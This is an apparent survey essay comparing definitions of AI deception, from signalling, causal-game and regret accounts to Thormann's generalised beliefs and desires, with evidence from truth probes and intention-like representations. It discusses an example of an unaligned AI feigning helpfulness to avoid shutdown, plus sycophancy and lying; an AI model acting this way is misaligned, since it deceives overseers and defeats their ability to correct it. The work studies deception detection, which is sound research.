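The householder meets all three conditions. The gardener sees the bag and breaks in, which suits the householder and would make sense if the bag meant that the house was empty. The conditions do not mention either person's beliefs.

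Because the definition has no condition on intention, it covers cases that the causal-game definition excludes, such as a weak army that always retreats in the war game. The target does not attack, which benefits the army and would be appropriate if retreating meant that the army was strong.

It is less clear what determines a signal's meaning. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) describes the philosopher Brian Skyrms's puzzle that signals are, in a sense, always honest if their meaning is determined by the conditions in which agents send them. If strong and weak armies both retreat, retreating carries no information about strength, so it can't falsely mean "strong". Kenton and colleagues' wording avoids this problem because the response only has to be appropriate *if* Y means X. But Tarsney objects that an outsider then has to judge which responses are appropriate.

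"Benefit" also needs explaining for an AI system. Kenton and colleagues suggest measuring it by the system's training objective or by the objective inferred from its behaviour outside training. Tarsney thinks the first measure is too narrow and the second brings back most of the difficulty of ascribing preferences. The target need not be worse off, so white lies count as deception.

### Incentives to deceive

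Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, built a mathematical definition inspired by Kenton and colleagues' a year before they published the one that uses belief and intention. In a Nash equilibrium, a deceiver has an incentive to deceive a target about a variable V if:

1. some policy that is worse for the deceiver would have led the target to decide differently;
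2. this would no longer be true if the target could observe V; and
3. the target decides differently from how it would if it observed V.

The second condition ensures that the deceiver influences the target only through what the target can learn about V.

In their main example, an AI system is equally likely to be aligned with human preferences or not, and a person decides whether to shut it down without knowing if it is aligned. The system gains 10 if it stays on and loses 10 if it is shut down. It also gains 1 for doing what it prefers and loses 1 for doing the opposite. An aligned system prefers to help people, and an unaligned one prefers not to. The person shuts down any system that doesn't help, so an unaligned system gets 10 − 1 = 9 by helping and 1 − 10 = −9 by refusing. It therefore helps. If the person knew it was unaligned, they would shut it down even if it helped, so it has an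 incentive to deceive them about its alignment.

The definition also covers deception as a side effect. For example, an AI system rewarded for predicting the location of a diamond might give coordinates too precise for its human operator to interpret. The operator would then have to guess whether the diamond is still in the vault, even though the system gains nothing from the operator's confusion.

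In another example, a system in a nuclear command has the goal of preventing launches and can block an intelligence report without knowing its contents. If an incoming attack is less likely than not, the commander will not launch without the report, so the system blocks it. This counts as an incentive to deceive, although the commander may be uncertain and have no false belief.

A definition this broad makes a strong guarantee possible. Ward and colleagues prove that if the deceiver affects the target's utility only through the target's decision, the target does best when the deceiver's policy is truthful. A policy is truthful if the target always acts as though it had observed V. The result holds because a target that observes V can ignore it, so observing V can't make its best policy worse.

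### False beliefs that serve a goal

A deceiver can also benefit from a false belief by luck. Suppose a language model makes up a reference and an impressed user gives the model a high rating. The model benefits from the user's false belief, but it might have made up the reference anyway.

In *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, Dung (2025) defines a system as capable of deception if it can cause false beliefs, or prevent true ones, through behaviour that occurs because those effects serve its goals. As Thormann explains, a system has a goal in this sense if ascribing the goal helps to explain or predict what the system does, and the goal need not be a state that controls its actions. Dung then compares the systems that meet this minimal condition on five dimensions: skill, learning, inclination to deceive, explicitness and awareness of their situation.

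The survey *AI Deception* goes back to signals but adds the target's belief. A signal is deceptive if:

1. the target's action brings the deceiver an actual or potential gain;
2. the action is rational given what the target believes; and
3. the target's belief conflicts with the deceiver's belief, though it need not be false.

The survey presents this definition as independent of mental states, but the third condition refers to what the deceiver believes. If Sartre's prisoner stood to gain from sending his interrogators to the cemetery, he deceived them by this definition, even though what they came to believe was true. For deception over many steps, the survey instead requires the target's beliefs to persistently diverge from the truth, so a deceiver who is wrong about the facts can meet one standard and fail the other.

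### Distance from an informed opinion

Tarsney's definition leaves out the deceiver's gain as well. A statement, which can be text of any length, is deceptive about a question if it tends to move the target's beliefs further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions". Under these conditions, she has seen all the relevant publicly available information and has had enough time to think about it, though she need not reason well.

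Tarsney avoids using the truth as the standard because developers or regulators would then have to decide what people ought to believe. That standard could also excuse a system that hid evidence of side effects to persuade people, correctly, that vaccines are generally safe.

Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.3 in some proposition and would have a credence of 0.6 under semi-ideal conditions. A statement that lowers her credence is deceptive, and so is one that raises it too far. If distance is the difference between the two credences, "too far" means above 0.9. For the general case Tarsney suggests a measure such as Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares whole probability distributions. The divergence of the informed credence from 0.3 is about 0.19, and from 0.87 it is about 0.23. Raising her credence to 0.87 would therefore be deceptive by this measure but not by the simple difference.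 (The divergence is not symmetric, and calculating it in the other direction reverses the result.)

This definition has more trouble with private facts. No public record shows that the householder plans to wait in the kitchen, so the gardener might be just as wrong under semi-ideal conditions as after seeing the bag. The same problem could arise with an AI system that lied about its own plans.

### Deception as regret

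Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, measure deception by what it costs the target. They use a partially observed Markov decision process, which is a model of an agent that acts step by step without seeing the full state of the world. The deceiver observes the state s and sends messages. The target updates its beliefs, using its own and possibly mistaken view of how the deceiver chooses messages, and then takes the action that looks best. Let b<sub>0</sub> be the target's belief before any message, b<sub>t</sub> its belief at step t, and r the target's reward. Then

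Regret = Σ<sub>t</sub> E[r(s, action chosen on b<sub>0</sub>)] − Σ<sub>t</sub> E[r(s, action chosen on b<sub>t</sub>)]

The deceiver is deceptive if the regret is positive, because the target would have done better never to have heard from it. If the regret is negative, Abdulhai and colleagues call the deceiver altruistic. (Their printed formula subtracts the terms in the opposite order, which contradicts their explanation of it.)

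The reward can be what the target gains from its task, the accuracy of its beliefs, or both. To see which comes closest to ordinary judgments, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 50 people to rate how deceptive a speaker was, on a scale from 1 to 5, in 1,500 interactions. These were the correlations with people's ratings:

| Scenario | Task regret | Belief regret | Both combined | GPT-4's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
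| Selling a house | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Advice from a nutritionist | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Small talk between colleagues | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

Abdulhai and colleagues learned the combined measure by regression, which gives it an advantage, so the comparison between the other two measures is more informative. In every scenario, people's ratings followed the damage to the target's beliefs more closely than the damage to their interests, but much of the variation in the ratings remains unexplained, especially for the nutritionist.

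### A true statement and an omission

Suppose a program sells houses and earns a reward whenever a buyer books a viewing. A builder repaired the roof of one house last spring, but an inspection report on the council's website shows that it still leaks. Luca views a house only if he is fairly sure the roof is sound. The owner would cut the price enough to make this house a bargain even with the leak, so a viewing is worth 2 to Luca, but he does not know about the price cut.

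In one conversation, Luca starts with a credence of 0.5 that the roof is sound. The program tells him, truthfully, that a builder repaired it last spring, and he raises his credence to 0.9 and books. In another, Luca starts with a credence of 0.9, the program doesn't mention the roof, and he books.

| Definition | True statement | Omission |
|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Deceptive | Deceptive |
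| Dung | Deceptive if the program makes it because the false belief leads to bookings | Deceptive if the program keeps quiet because Luca's ignorance leads to bookings |
| *AI Deception* | Deceptive if the program believes that the roof leaks | The same, if silence counts as a signal |
| Tarsney | Deceptive | Not deceptive |
| Abdulhai and colleagues, task reward | Altruistic (regret −2) | Neutral (regret 0) |
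| Abdulhai and colleagues, belief accuracy | Deceptive | Neutral |

The two versions of regret give different results for the true statement because the false belief happens to benefit Luca. Given the user study's findings, people would probably agree with the version based on beliefs.

The disagreement about the omission is more serious. Luca's credence is 0.9 before and after the conversation, so a definition that requires a change in his beliefs does not count the omission as deception. The belief misalignment measure in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* has the same limitation, which is why it was zero for the war game. These definitions can count an omission as deception only if it makes another of the program's statements misleading, or if Luca takes the silence as evidence.

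### The objection from honest error

When people mislead others by saying something they believe, we usually call it a mistake, not deception. Thormann argues that definitions that leave out the deceiver's beliefs can't reliably distinguish the two, and gives a human example and an AI example.

In the human case, it is Monday, but Mary's phone shows the wrong date and she thinks it is Tuesday. She tells John to hurry to a Tuesday seminar. He laughs at her for not knowing the days of the week. She hates it when he belittles her, so she shows him the phone, and he comes to believe it is Tuesday. Mary has moved John away from what he would believe if he had the relevant information, so her statement is deceptive by Tarsney's definition. John's false belief also serves her goal of not being mocked, so Thormann holds that her behaviour meets Dung's condition too. But if John later accused her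 of deceiving him, she could fairly reply that she had also believed it was Tuesday.

Dung's condition would excuse too many liars if we defended it by saying that Mary acts because John's *believing* it is Tuesday helps her, and that the falsity of the belief plays no part. Showing him the phone would work just as well if it really were Tuesday. But a salesperson who lies about a product's quality likewise wants the customer to believe that the quality is high, and would be equally happy if it were.

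In the hypothetical AI case, a language model has learned from internet forums that there is a seahorse emoji, although Unicode, the standard that defines emoji, doesn't include one. The model represents the emoji's existence as true, just as it represents Paris as the capital of France. When a user asks whether the emoji exists, the model says it does and links to one of the forum posts, which convinces her. The answer is deceptive by Tarsney's definition. It also meets Dung's condition if the model has the goal of satisfying users and if convincing them with sources serves that goal.

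The survey's definition handles both cases better than the others above. Mary and John end up with the same belief, and so do the model and its user (if the model has beliefs), so the third condition fails. But it fails only because it refers to the deceiver's belief, which the functional approach was supposed to do without.

### Replies to the objection

Kenton and colleagues included the benefit condition partly to exclude errors. They count an untrue signal as an error if it does not benefit the system. They distinguish errors from deception because the remedies differ. Errors have many causes, including chance, while developers may be able to prevent deception by changing what benefits the system. But the condition does not exclude errors that benefit the system, as both of Thormann's cases can.

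The survey also has a test for whether a hallucination, meaning content that a model makes up, is deceptive. It counts as deception if it becomes more likely as the benefit to the model increases, recurs in similar contexts, and affects what the target believes and does. One could test the seahorse answer by varying whether the model gains anything by convincing the user. If the model gives the same answer either way, the answer fails the first part of the test and is just an error. This seems right, but the test works much like the behavioural tests for intention. It can also give the wrong result when training has rewarded a mistake. A model could learn to give a popular false answer more often where users reward it, while still representing the answer as true.

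Tarsney can accept that the definition covers honest errors, because its purpose is to set a stricter standard for AI systems than for people. Society tolerates mild deception between people, such as a lawyer's professed confidence in a client, because people expect it and are fairly evenly matched. An AI system, however, can send personalised messages to millions of people, and may learn to mislead them without saying anything false. *Behavioral and Strategic Deception in Large Language Models* also uses "deception" broadly, for hallucination and sycophancy as well as strategic deception, but distinguishes outputs that are by-products of training from those a model selects as a means to an end.

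A standard based only on honesty would also leave a loophole, because, as Ward and colleagues point out, a system could satisfy some definitions of honesty and still deceive people by manipulating its own beliefs. For example, a program that avoided reading inspection reports could sincerely tell every buyer that it knew of no problems with the roof. A standard based on the program's effect on buyers would still cover this case.

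Thormann agrees with Tarsney that a persuasive system is dangerous whatever is happening inside it, but argues that internal states help identify which systems are dangerous. A system that keeps track of what its target believes can adapt its deception to that target, while one that only repeats errors probably can't. Tarsney partly grants this, noting that a system intending to deceive might do so in a wider range of circumstances.

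Dung makes the largest concession. According to Thormann, Dung explicitly agrees that if a system has beliefs, whether it deceives depends more on those beliefs than on whether the false beliefs it causes serve its goals. Mary is then not a counterexample, because she has beliefs and Dung's condition was meant for systems that may not have any. But whether the seahorse answer is deceptive now depends on whether the model's representation counts as a belief. Thormann thinks even a state with only some features of belief should matter, and defines deception in terms of such states.

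### Measuring harm to the target

These definitions can add to a theory that includes belief and intention. The logical and causal definitions determine whether a deceiver deceived a target, but not how badly. Once a definition based on intention establishes that the householder deceived the gardener, we can use a distance measure to calculate how far she misled him, and regret to calculate how much worse off this left him.

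The measurement requires a baseline. The target's starting beliefs don't work for omissions. One alternative is what the target would have believed if the deceiver had been honest, but someone would have to decide what an honest speaker would have said, since nobody can tell a target everything. Tarsney's baseline avoids that decision, but evaluators would need to record people's beliefs before and after they read a model's output, and again after they had studied the question properly. Tarsney estimates that this would take thousands of hours of work for a single model, and therefore proposes training other AI systems to detect misleading statements and add context.

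It also requires choosing which question to judge the target's beliefs on. A teacher who says that electrons orbit the nucleus like planets gives pupils a better idea of what an atom contains but a worse idea of how electrons move. Under Tarsney's definition, the statement can be deceptive about how electrons move without being deceptive about what an atom contains. Abdulhai and colleagues don't say whether a message is deceptive if it makes the target's beliefs slightly worse overall but improves the ones that matter for the target's task.

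No measure of harm to the target can detect a failed attempt to deceive. If the gardener sees through the trick and stays at home, his beliefs are accurate and he has lost nothing, so his regret is zero, just as it would be if the householder had never packed the bag.

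## Beliefs and desires defined by the job an internal state does

Thormann keeps the traditional form of the definition but replaces belief and intention with states that are easier to have. The aim is to exclude honest errors without settling whether AI systems have beliefs.

The proposal builds on a research programme by Chalmers, who wants to explain AI systems in terms of their attitudes to propositions. This takes more than knowing which concepts are active inside a system, because a system in which "kill" and "humans" are both active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", a record of the most relevant attitudes a system has over time. In a neural network, attitudes in use would be in the activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes an input, and dormant attitudes would be in the weights, the numbers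 it learns in training.

People usually think of beliefs as mental states, so anyone who doubts that AI systems have minds will doubt that they have beliefs. Chalmers therefore suggests *generalised* propositional attitudes, which don't require a mind. A thermostat, for example, might represent the temperature as 60 degrees and aim for 70. Chalmers leaves the exact conditions for having these attitudes to future work. Thormann supplies these conditions for generalised belief (g-belief) and generalised desire (g-desire).

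### Two conditions

A g-belief produces behaviour only in combination with a g-desire, so Thormann defines the two together. Suppose that an entity can be in states B(p) and D(q), for various propositions p and q. B is g-belief and D is g-desire if:

1. B(p) and D(q) together function to cause behaviour that tends to bring about q if p is true; and
2. for each such pair, the entity could have a sufficiently different p′ in place of p, or a sufficiently different q′ in place of q, and either change would function to cause different behaviour.

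The householder meets both conditions. She believes the gardener is watching the front window and wants him to think she is leaving, so she packs there. If she believed he was behind the house, she would pack in the back bedroom. If she wanted him to think she was staying, she would sit down with a book.

A table might meet the condition on causing behaviour, if "behaviour" covers any effect on the world. Its legs function to keep it stable so that people can sit at it, and one could say that it g-believes that four legs are stable and g-desires that people sit at it. But a table can't take off a leg to keep people away, so it fails the condition on flexibility.

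An animal's alarm call signals both that a predator is near and that it is time to flee. The philosopher Ruth Millikan called states that describe the world and direct behaviour at once "pushmi-pullyu representations". If the call always triggers the same response, the information never comes apart from the motive, and the call is no evidence of a g-belief about predators or a g-desire to escape. (Thormann suspects that many animals do have g-beliefs, just not in virtue of calls like this.)

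A thermostat meets these conditions. With a reading of 17 degrees and a target of 20, it turns the heating on. It turns the heating off if the reading rises to 22 or someone lowers the target to 15. Its g-beliefs and g-desires all have the form "the temperature is x". Taken literally, though, the flexibility condition excludes a thermostat whose dial stops at 30 degrees, because in a room at 40 degrees no available target would turn the heating on. Requiring flexibility for most pairs instead of every pair would avoid this.

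"Function" in both conditions refers to a state's history. A state has the function of causing certain behaviour if it exists because it causes such behaviour, whether a designer intended this or training or evolution favoured it. Philosophers call this an etiological function, and it allows for malfunction. Suppose the thermostat's sensor sticks at 17 degrees in a room at 22. The thermostat then has a false g-belief, because the designers put the sensor there to track the room's temperature. If only present effects counted, the sensor's state might represent only the sensor's position, and it could never be wrong. Deception requires that the target can have false g-beliefs, so the definition needs a notion of function that allows for them.

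### Strategic deception, clause by clause

On Thormann's definition, a deceiver strategically deceives a target about p if:

1. the deceiver's behaviour causes the target to g-believe p, which is false, or prevents the target from coming to g-believe not-p;
2. the deceiver g-believes not-p;
3. the deceiver g-desires that the target g-believe p, or that the target not g-believe not-p;
4. the deceiver g-believes that this behaviour makes the target g-believe p; and
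5. the behaviour results from these attitudes in the way that they function to cause behaviour.

For a human target, "believe" can replace "g-believe". The gardener comes to believe, falsely, that the householder is leaving, while she believes she is staying. She wants him to think she is leaving, believes packing by the window will make him think so, and packs for that reason. Suppose instead that the plan made her so nervous that she dropped a suitcase down the stairs, and he concluded from the noise that she was packing. She would still want him to think she was leaving, but the noise would not result from that desire in the right way.

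Thormann calls the behaviour attempted strategic deception if every clause holds except the one about the effect on the target. This covers the householder when the gardener sees through her trick, and Sartre's prisoner, whose interrogators ended up with a true belief. The definition is also broader than the traditional one because it includes keeping the target ignorant. If the householder hides a letter that shows she will be home, she prevents the gardener from learning the truth. But she need not believe that hiding it will make him think she is leaving, so for her act to count as strategic deception, the clause about what the deceiver g-believes needs an alternative that covers keeping the target ignorant.

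The deceiver's attitudes must be about the target's g-beliefs. A thermostat can't deceive anyone because it has attitudes only about temperatures. A deceiver's attitudes can still be limited to a very narrow domain. Thormann imagines a system trained to play one game. It has states that track whether a move makes the opponent g-believe something, and that lead it to make the move when this g-belief improves its chance of winning. Such a system could strategically deceive, but only within the game.

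It may be hard to tell whether a poker program's internal states are about its opponents' beliefs. The program could win just as often by tracking whether a raise makes opponents fold, without representing what they think about its cards. Distinguishing these possibilities would require situations in which the same false belief leads opponents to act differently. If the program predicted those different actions, it would more plausibly be representing the belief.

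The definition also separates cases that look alike from outside. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief to achieve some result. Smith and colleagues distinguish it from "conditioned deception", a reflex produced by evolution or training, such as an opossum's feigning death. If an opossum always plays dead when it perceives a predator, its behaviour, like the alarm call, is no evidence of g-attitudes. The same is true of a language model that flatters every user because training penalised disagreement. If the model adjusted its flattery to what each user was likely to believe, it could meet the definition.

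Likewise, knowing that the army in the war game always defends is no longer enough to tell whether it strategically deceives. A program that outputs "defend" without registering the army's strength has no g-belief that the army is weak, so it doesn't strategically deceive. A program with the same policy does strategically deceive if it registers the weakness and works out that defending will hide it.

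### Stricter standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set stricter requirements for calling an internal state belief-like. They look inside language models partly because the usual ways of measuring belief don't work on them. Researchers can give people a reason to report their real credences by paying them according to the accuracy of their forecasts, but a language model can't receive the money and may not care about it. However, researchers can read and change every number inside the model.

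The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that receives a model's activations and has to say whether the statement the model has just processed is true. A linear probe does this with a weighted sum of the activations. Its weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, called a truth direction if true statements lie further along it than false ones. Herrmann and Levinstein want a representation found in this way to have four properties, each of which comes in degrees:

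- *Accuracy.* It is mostly right about statements on which the model should have true beliefs.
- *Coherence.* It gives a statement and its negation opposite values, gives rewordings the same value, and extends to logical combinations such as "p and q".
- *Uniformity.* The same way of reading it works across different subjects.
- *Use.* The model uses it as one would use a belief in determining its output.

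Accuracy is not enough because researchers can test it only on settled facts, where truth goes along with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. Probes from 2023 were over 80 per cent accurate on common facts, but their accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. For example, they know that the number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd without counting them. But coherence is not enough either, because the statements that are true in some merely possible world are just as coherent as those that are true in ours.

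One can test whether a model uses a representation by changing the representation and seeing what happens to the output. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella, rather than a newspaper or an apple, for a walk in the rain. If pushing its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity makes it recommend the newspaper instead, it was probably using that representation.

G-beliefs have to meet the standard of use, because they are defined by their part in causing behaviour. Thormann does not require uniformity, since a state can do its job even if no one has a convenient way to find it. Accuracy and coherence matter less for g-beliefs than for beliefs. For example, a chat system rewarded in training for pleasing people might benefit from the g-belief that every user's idea is brilliant.

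### What probes for truth have found

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of four open-weight models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. A perfect probe gets 1, guessing gets 0.5, and a probe that scores every false statement above every true one gets 0.

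In the 32-layer model that they discuss most, probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onward. On negated statements like "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored about 0. One would expect this if the early layers represented whether a city and a country go together, which they do in true positive statements but not in true negated ones. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way handled both kinds of statement.

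Truth also became readable in later layers for harder statements. It was readable in the early to middle layers for facts about one or two cities, but only much later for arithmetic or for counting over five or six cities. Probes generalised significantly worse when a statement took a few more steps to check. These results are evidence against a single truth direction, but Herrmann and Levinstein would still accept a representation that moved between layers as uniform if researchers had a general method for finding it.

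In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes trained on one kind of truth work on others, mainly in Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model. They used statements that are true by definition, by observation, by logic, in fiction or in ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. These probes scored only about 0.55 on two sets of supposed lies, but a probe trained on all the data together did well on every set.

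One of these sets consists of sycophantic answers. The model first answered a science or mathematics question without any context. It then saw the question again with a note from a user who claimed expertise and favoured a particular answer. If it switched to the user's answer, Ying and colleagues counted this as a lie. But someone who hears that a mathematician disagrees may sincerely change their mind. If the model did so, its second answer was not a lie, and a probe for belief should not have flagged it. (This is one form of a wider difficulty that Smith and colleagues raise, that researchers have few examples they can confidently label as strategic deception.)

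For the other set, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, and Ying and colleagues counted *true* statements as lies because they went against the user's expectations, though these are not lies on the usual definition. A probe that still tracked truth would have got almost everything backwards and scored near 0. The score of 0.55 therefore suggests that the probes had mostly stopped tracking truth once the prompt called for dishonesty, which is when tracking truth matters most for detecting deception.

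Their most important result for a theory of belief is that pushing the activations along a direction specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers than in incorrect ones. Pushing them along the general direction made performance slightly worse. The specific directions are therefore better candidates for g-belief, because they meet the standard of use, which g-belief requires, and the general direction apparently does not. Only the general direction meets the standard of uniformity, but g-belief does not require it.

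Coherence is also a matter of degree in practice. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) finds little exact probabilistic coherence in models' representations and proposes measuring how far they depart from the formal theory. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a third category for statements that are neither true nor false. A probe with only two categories has to label these statements true or false, so it may appear to detect a belief where the model has none.

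### Standards for intention

The philosopher Iwan Williams sets standards for intention in *Intention-like representations in language models?* (2025) and explains them in *#26 Iwan Williams*, an episode of the AITEC Philosophy Podcast. Thormann suggests that a g-desire counts as a g-intention if there is no stronger g-desire to the contrary, and holds that this requires two of Williams's five properties:

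| Property | What it involves | Required for g-intention |
|---|---|---|
| Directive function | The state works to change the world, as an intention to put beer in the fridge does and a belief that there is beer in it does not | Yes |
| Distality | Intentions can concern the next second or next summer | No |
| Abstraction | Intentions can leave details open, like an intention to find a well-paid job | No |
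| Commitment | An intention settles a choice between options and resists reconsideration | Yes |
| Planning | An intention prompts further intentions about means and rules out conflicting ones | No |

Williams looks for these properties in two kinds of representation. One is the function vector, which represents a task. After seeing pairs such as "rich, poor" and "young, old", a language model completes "up" with "down". Researchers extracted the representation responsible for this, and when they inserted it while the model was processing only the word "common", the model answered "rare".

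The other comes from 2025 research on Claude, Anthropic's language model. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A representation of "rabbit" was active before the second line began. It influenced both the rhyme and the words leading up to it, which looks like an end shaping the choice of means.

Williams finds good evidence of planning in the poem, and some distality and abstraction in both cases. The evidence for commitment is weakest. Other possible endings, such as "habit", were active at the same time as "rabbit", and each seemed to have some influence on the line. The model then sampled its words from a probability distribution, so another run could have ended differently. An intention would have ruled out the other endings, but the model's representations only made one ending more likely.

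### Evidence about the target's beliefs

A model could represent truth and have intention-like states without being able to deceive strategically. To do so, it would also have to represent how its own behaviour affects other agents' beliefs, and use that representation to choose what to say. Thormann finds only partial evidence for this.

A 2024 experiment prompted models to answer honestly or lie about true and false statements. In models able to lie, the final layers represented true statements the way they would otherwise represent false ones, and vice versa. Replacing the "lying" activations with "honest" ones made the models answer honestly. This suggests that a model has separate states for what is true and for what to do about it, as the flexibility condition requires. But a model can lie on instruction without any view about what the listener will believe.

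In another study, models read stories in which a character forms a belief, and probes could recover both what the character believed and whether it was true. Thormann proposes combining the two approaches. Researchers would train a probe to recognise when another agent acquires a false belief, then check whether the same representation is active at the end of a model's own deceptive answer. If disrupting that representation made the model worse at deceiving, the representation would probably have the causal role the definition requires.

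### Objections and replies

Thormann deliberately makes the conditions easy to meet, so that the attitudes are uncontroversial to ascribe. Even a thermostat has g-beliefs, and Thormann relies on the definition of deception to exclude simple systems. That definition does not fit people, because someone's g-beliefs and g-desires might cause another person's false belief in the way the definition requires without the behaviour being intentional. Thormann concedes this and offers the definition only for systems that don't uncontroversially have real beliefs and intentions. A framework that covered both people and machines would therefore need something stronger, or a rule for switching between g-attitudes and real ones.

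Another objection is that desire, unlike intention, involves no commitment. Defining g-intention as a g-desire with no stronger competing g-desire captures how an intention settles a choice, but not how people stick to their intentions over time. This may not matter much for deception, which depends on the intention with which someone acts, because the definition already requires the deceiver's g-desire to produce the behaviour.

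A harder objection to answer is that nobody can establish what a state's function is. Williams points out that language models spend much of their training predicting the next word of existing text, without producing any text themselves. A state that now steers a model's output may have survived training because it helped with prediction. Its function would then be to describe the text, and its power to direct behaviour would be a side effect. Thormann replies that it would be a huge coincidence if states so useful for guiding output had emerged for some other reason. This makes it likely that training selected the state for something, but not that it selected the state for tracking truth. A state that tracked what is socially acceptable to say could have been just as useful. Williams is now examining whether determining what a system represents requires knowing its history at all.

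Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object to matching internal states to beliefs, desires and intentions, which they consider too fragile unless it is grounded in behaviour. The probes that gave reversed results on negated sentences support this objection, since they had looked excellent on the kind of sentence tested before. *A problem to solve before building a deception detector* raises the related problem that it is unclear how descriptions in terms of intentions relate to descriptions of a model's algorithms.

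Thormann's conditions are one answer to that problem, because they specify what an algorithm's states would have to do to count as g-beliefs and g-desires. Thormann adds that behaviour will sometimes be the best evidence of such states, and that an interpretationist could ascribe them whenever they best explain what a system does. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) gives some reason to think this can work. It inferred models' beliefs from their responses to different prompts in medical screening, the bluffing game Werewolf and forecasts of social science experiments, and concluded that belief was a useful abstraction for predicting what highly capable models do.

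## Which notion of belief the definition needs

Researchers have defined deception using belief as acceptance, belief as credence and belief as an all-or-nothing attitude. The same agent can believe something under one of these notions and not under another, which changes who counts as a liar and who counts as deceived. A definition from one framework therefore can't simply be combined with the notion of belief from another. Published examples tend to suit the definitions they come with, so we need some invented cases to show how much the choice of notion matters.

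### Knowledge that makes no difference

According to the test for acceptance, the army that always defends in the war game has no belief about its own strength, even when it has just seen that it is strong.

Suppose we put this notion of belief into BIC's formulas and treat defending as a way of communicating "I am strong". A sincere speaker must believe what it communicates, and a liar must believe the opposite. Neither army believes that it is strong or that it is weak, so both are bullshitting, even though each knows its own strength. If belief means high credence instead, the strong army is sincere and the weak army is lying.

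*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* describes such cases more cautiously. If an agent would act the same whether or not p is true, its belief about p is "unidentifiable" from its behaviour. This concerns what an observer can tell, so the army may still have a belief. But because the army always defends, Ward and colleagues infer that it does not believe it is strong, and they need this inference to show that it deceives. The inference is correct in the war game, because a weak army doesn't think it is strong.

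It does do harm in the following invented case. A salesperson praises every kettle in the shop, good or bad. Most of them are good, so customers buy what he praises and walk away from anything he won't. He has tested one kettle and is sure it is good, but it has a fault that he had no way of finding. He praises it and a customer buys it. All three clauses of the 2023 definition hold:

- He intends her decision, since he would have saved his breath if she had been certain to buy.
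- She acts as though she knew the kettle was good, and would have left if she had known about the fault, so she has a false belief.
- He would have praised the kettle whatever he knew about it, so by the acceptance test he does not believe it is good.

Yet he has made an honest mistake, even if he would have lied had he needed to. The requirement that the deceiver not believe p is supposed to excuse mistakes, as it excuses the tennis umpire's. If belief means acceptance, the requirement excuses only speakers whose statements depend on what they know.

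Philosophers who define belief by dispositions to behave face the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on belief gives the example of a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks that Stalin's purges are wrong and keeps this to himself. Another is an American homebody whose belief that there is at least one church in Nice will never affect what he does. One reply is that the Muscovite would speak up in a different political climate. Similarly, we could give the army a second decision, whether to telephone secretly for reinforcements. Only a weak army would call, so the strong army now counts as believing that it is strong. But it seems odd that being able to call for reinforcements should give the army this belief.

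### An open bribe

The acceptance test can also be wrong about the target. Suppose an army is strong with probability 0.6 and only the army knows whether it is. A neighbour is deciding whether to attack. An attack gains the neighbour 3 if the army is weak and loses it 1 if the army is strong, so it is worth 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 on average. Staying at home is worth 0. The army would lose 3 in an attack whether it is strong or weak, so in either case it openly offers the neighbour 1 to stay at home. The neighbour takes the money, because 1 is more than 0.6.

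Now suppose that the army is weak. The neighbour knows what the payment is for and knows that a strong army would have offered it too. It still thinks the army is strong with probability 0.6, which is the right credence given what it can know. Nobody has misled it about anything, but the 2023 definition implies that the army has deceived it:

- *The army intends the neighbour's decision.* If the neighbour were certain to stay at home, the army would keep its money.
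- *The neighbour has a false belief.* It stays at home, as it would if it knew that the army was strong. If it knew that the army was weak, it would attack, because 3 is more than 1. So it believes that the army is strong.
- *The army does not believe that it is strong.* It would pay either way, so it fails the acceptance test. It also knows that it is weak, so this holds on any notion of belief.

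But acceptance depends on what the neighbour stands to gain as well as on what it thinks. Let c be its credence that the army is strong. Attacking is then worth 3(1 − c) − c, or 3 − 4c. Without the payment, the neighbour attacks if c is below 0.75. With the payment, it attacks only if c is below 0.5. Its credence is 0.6, so the payment stops it from attacking even though its credence hasn't changed.

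Roderick Chisholm raised a version of this objection in 1957 against attempts to define belief by behaviour. People who expect rain take an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry, so someone who likes getting wet may expect rain and still leave the umbrella at home.

Adding a clause that requires causation would not help. Ward and colleagues explain their second clause as requiring that the target "is in fact caused to have a false belief", but the clause itself requires only that the target has one. Without the payment, the neighbour would have attacked, as it would if it knew that the army was weak. It would therefore have accepted the truth, so the payment caused it to accept a falsehood.

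If we required the deceiver to work through evidence, as in the definition that excludes Andrew's operation on Ben's brain, the bribe would no longer count as deception, but neither would the weak army's choice to defend. Every army would offer the payment, and every army in the war game defends, so neither action is evidence of strength.

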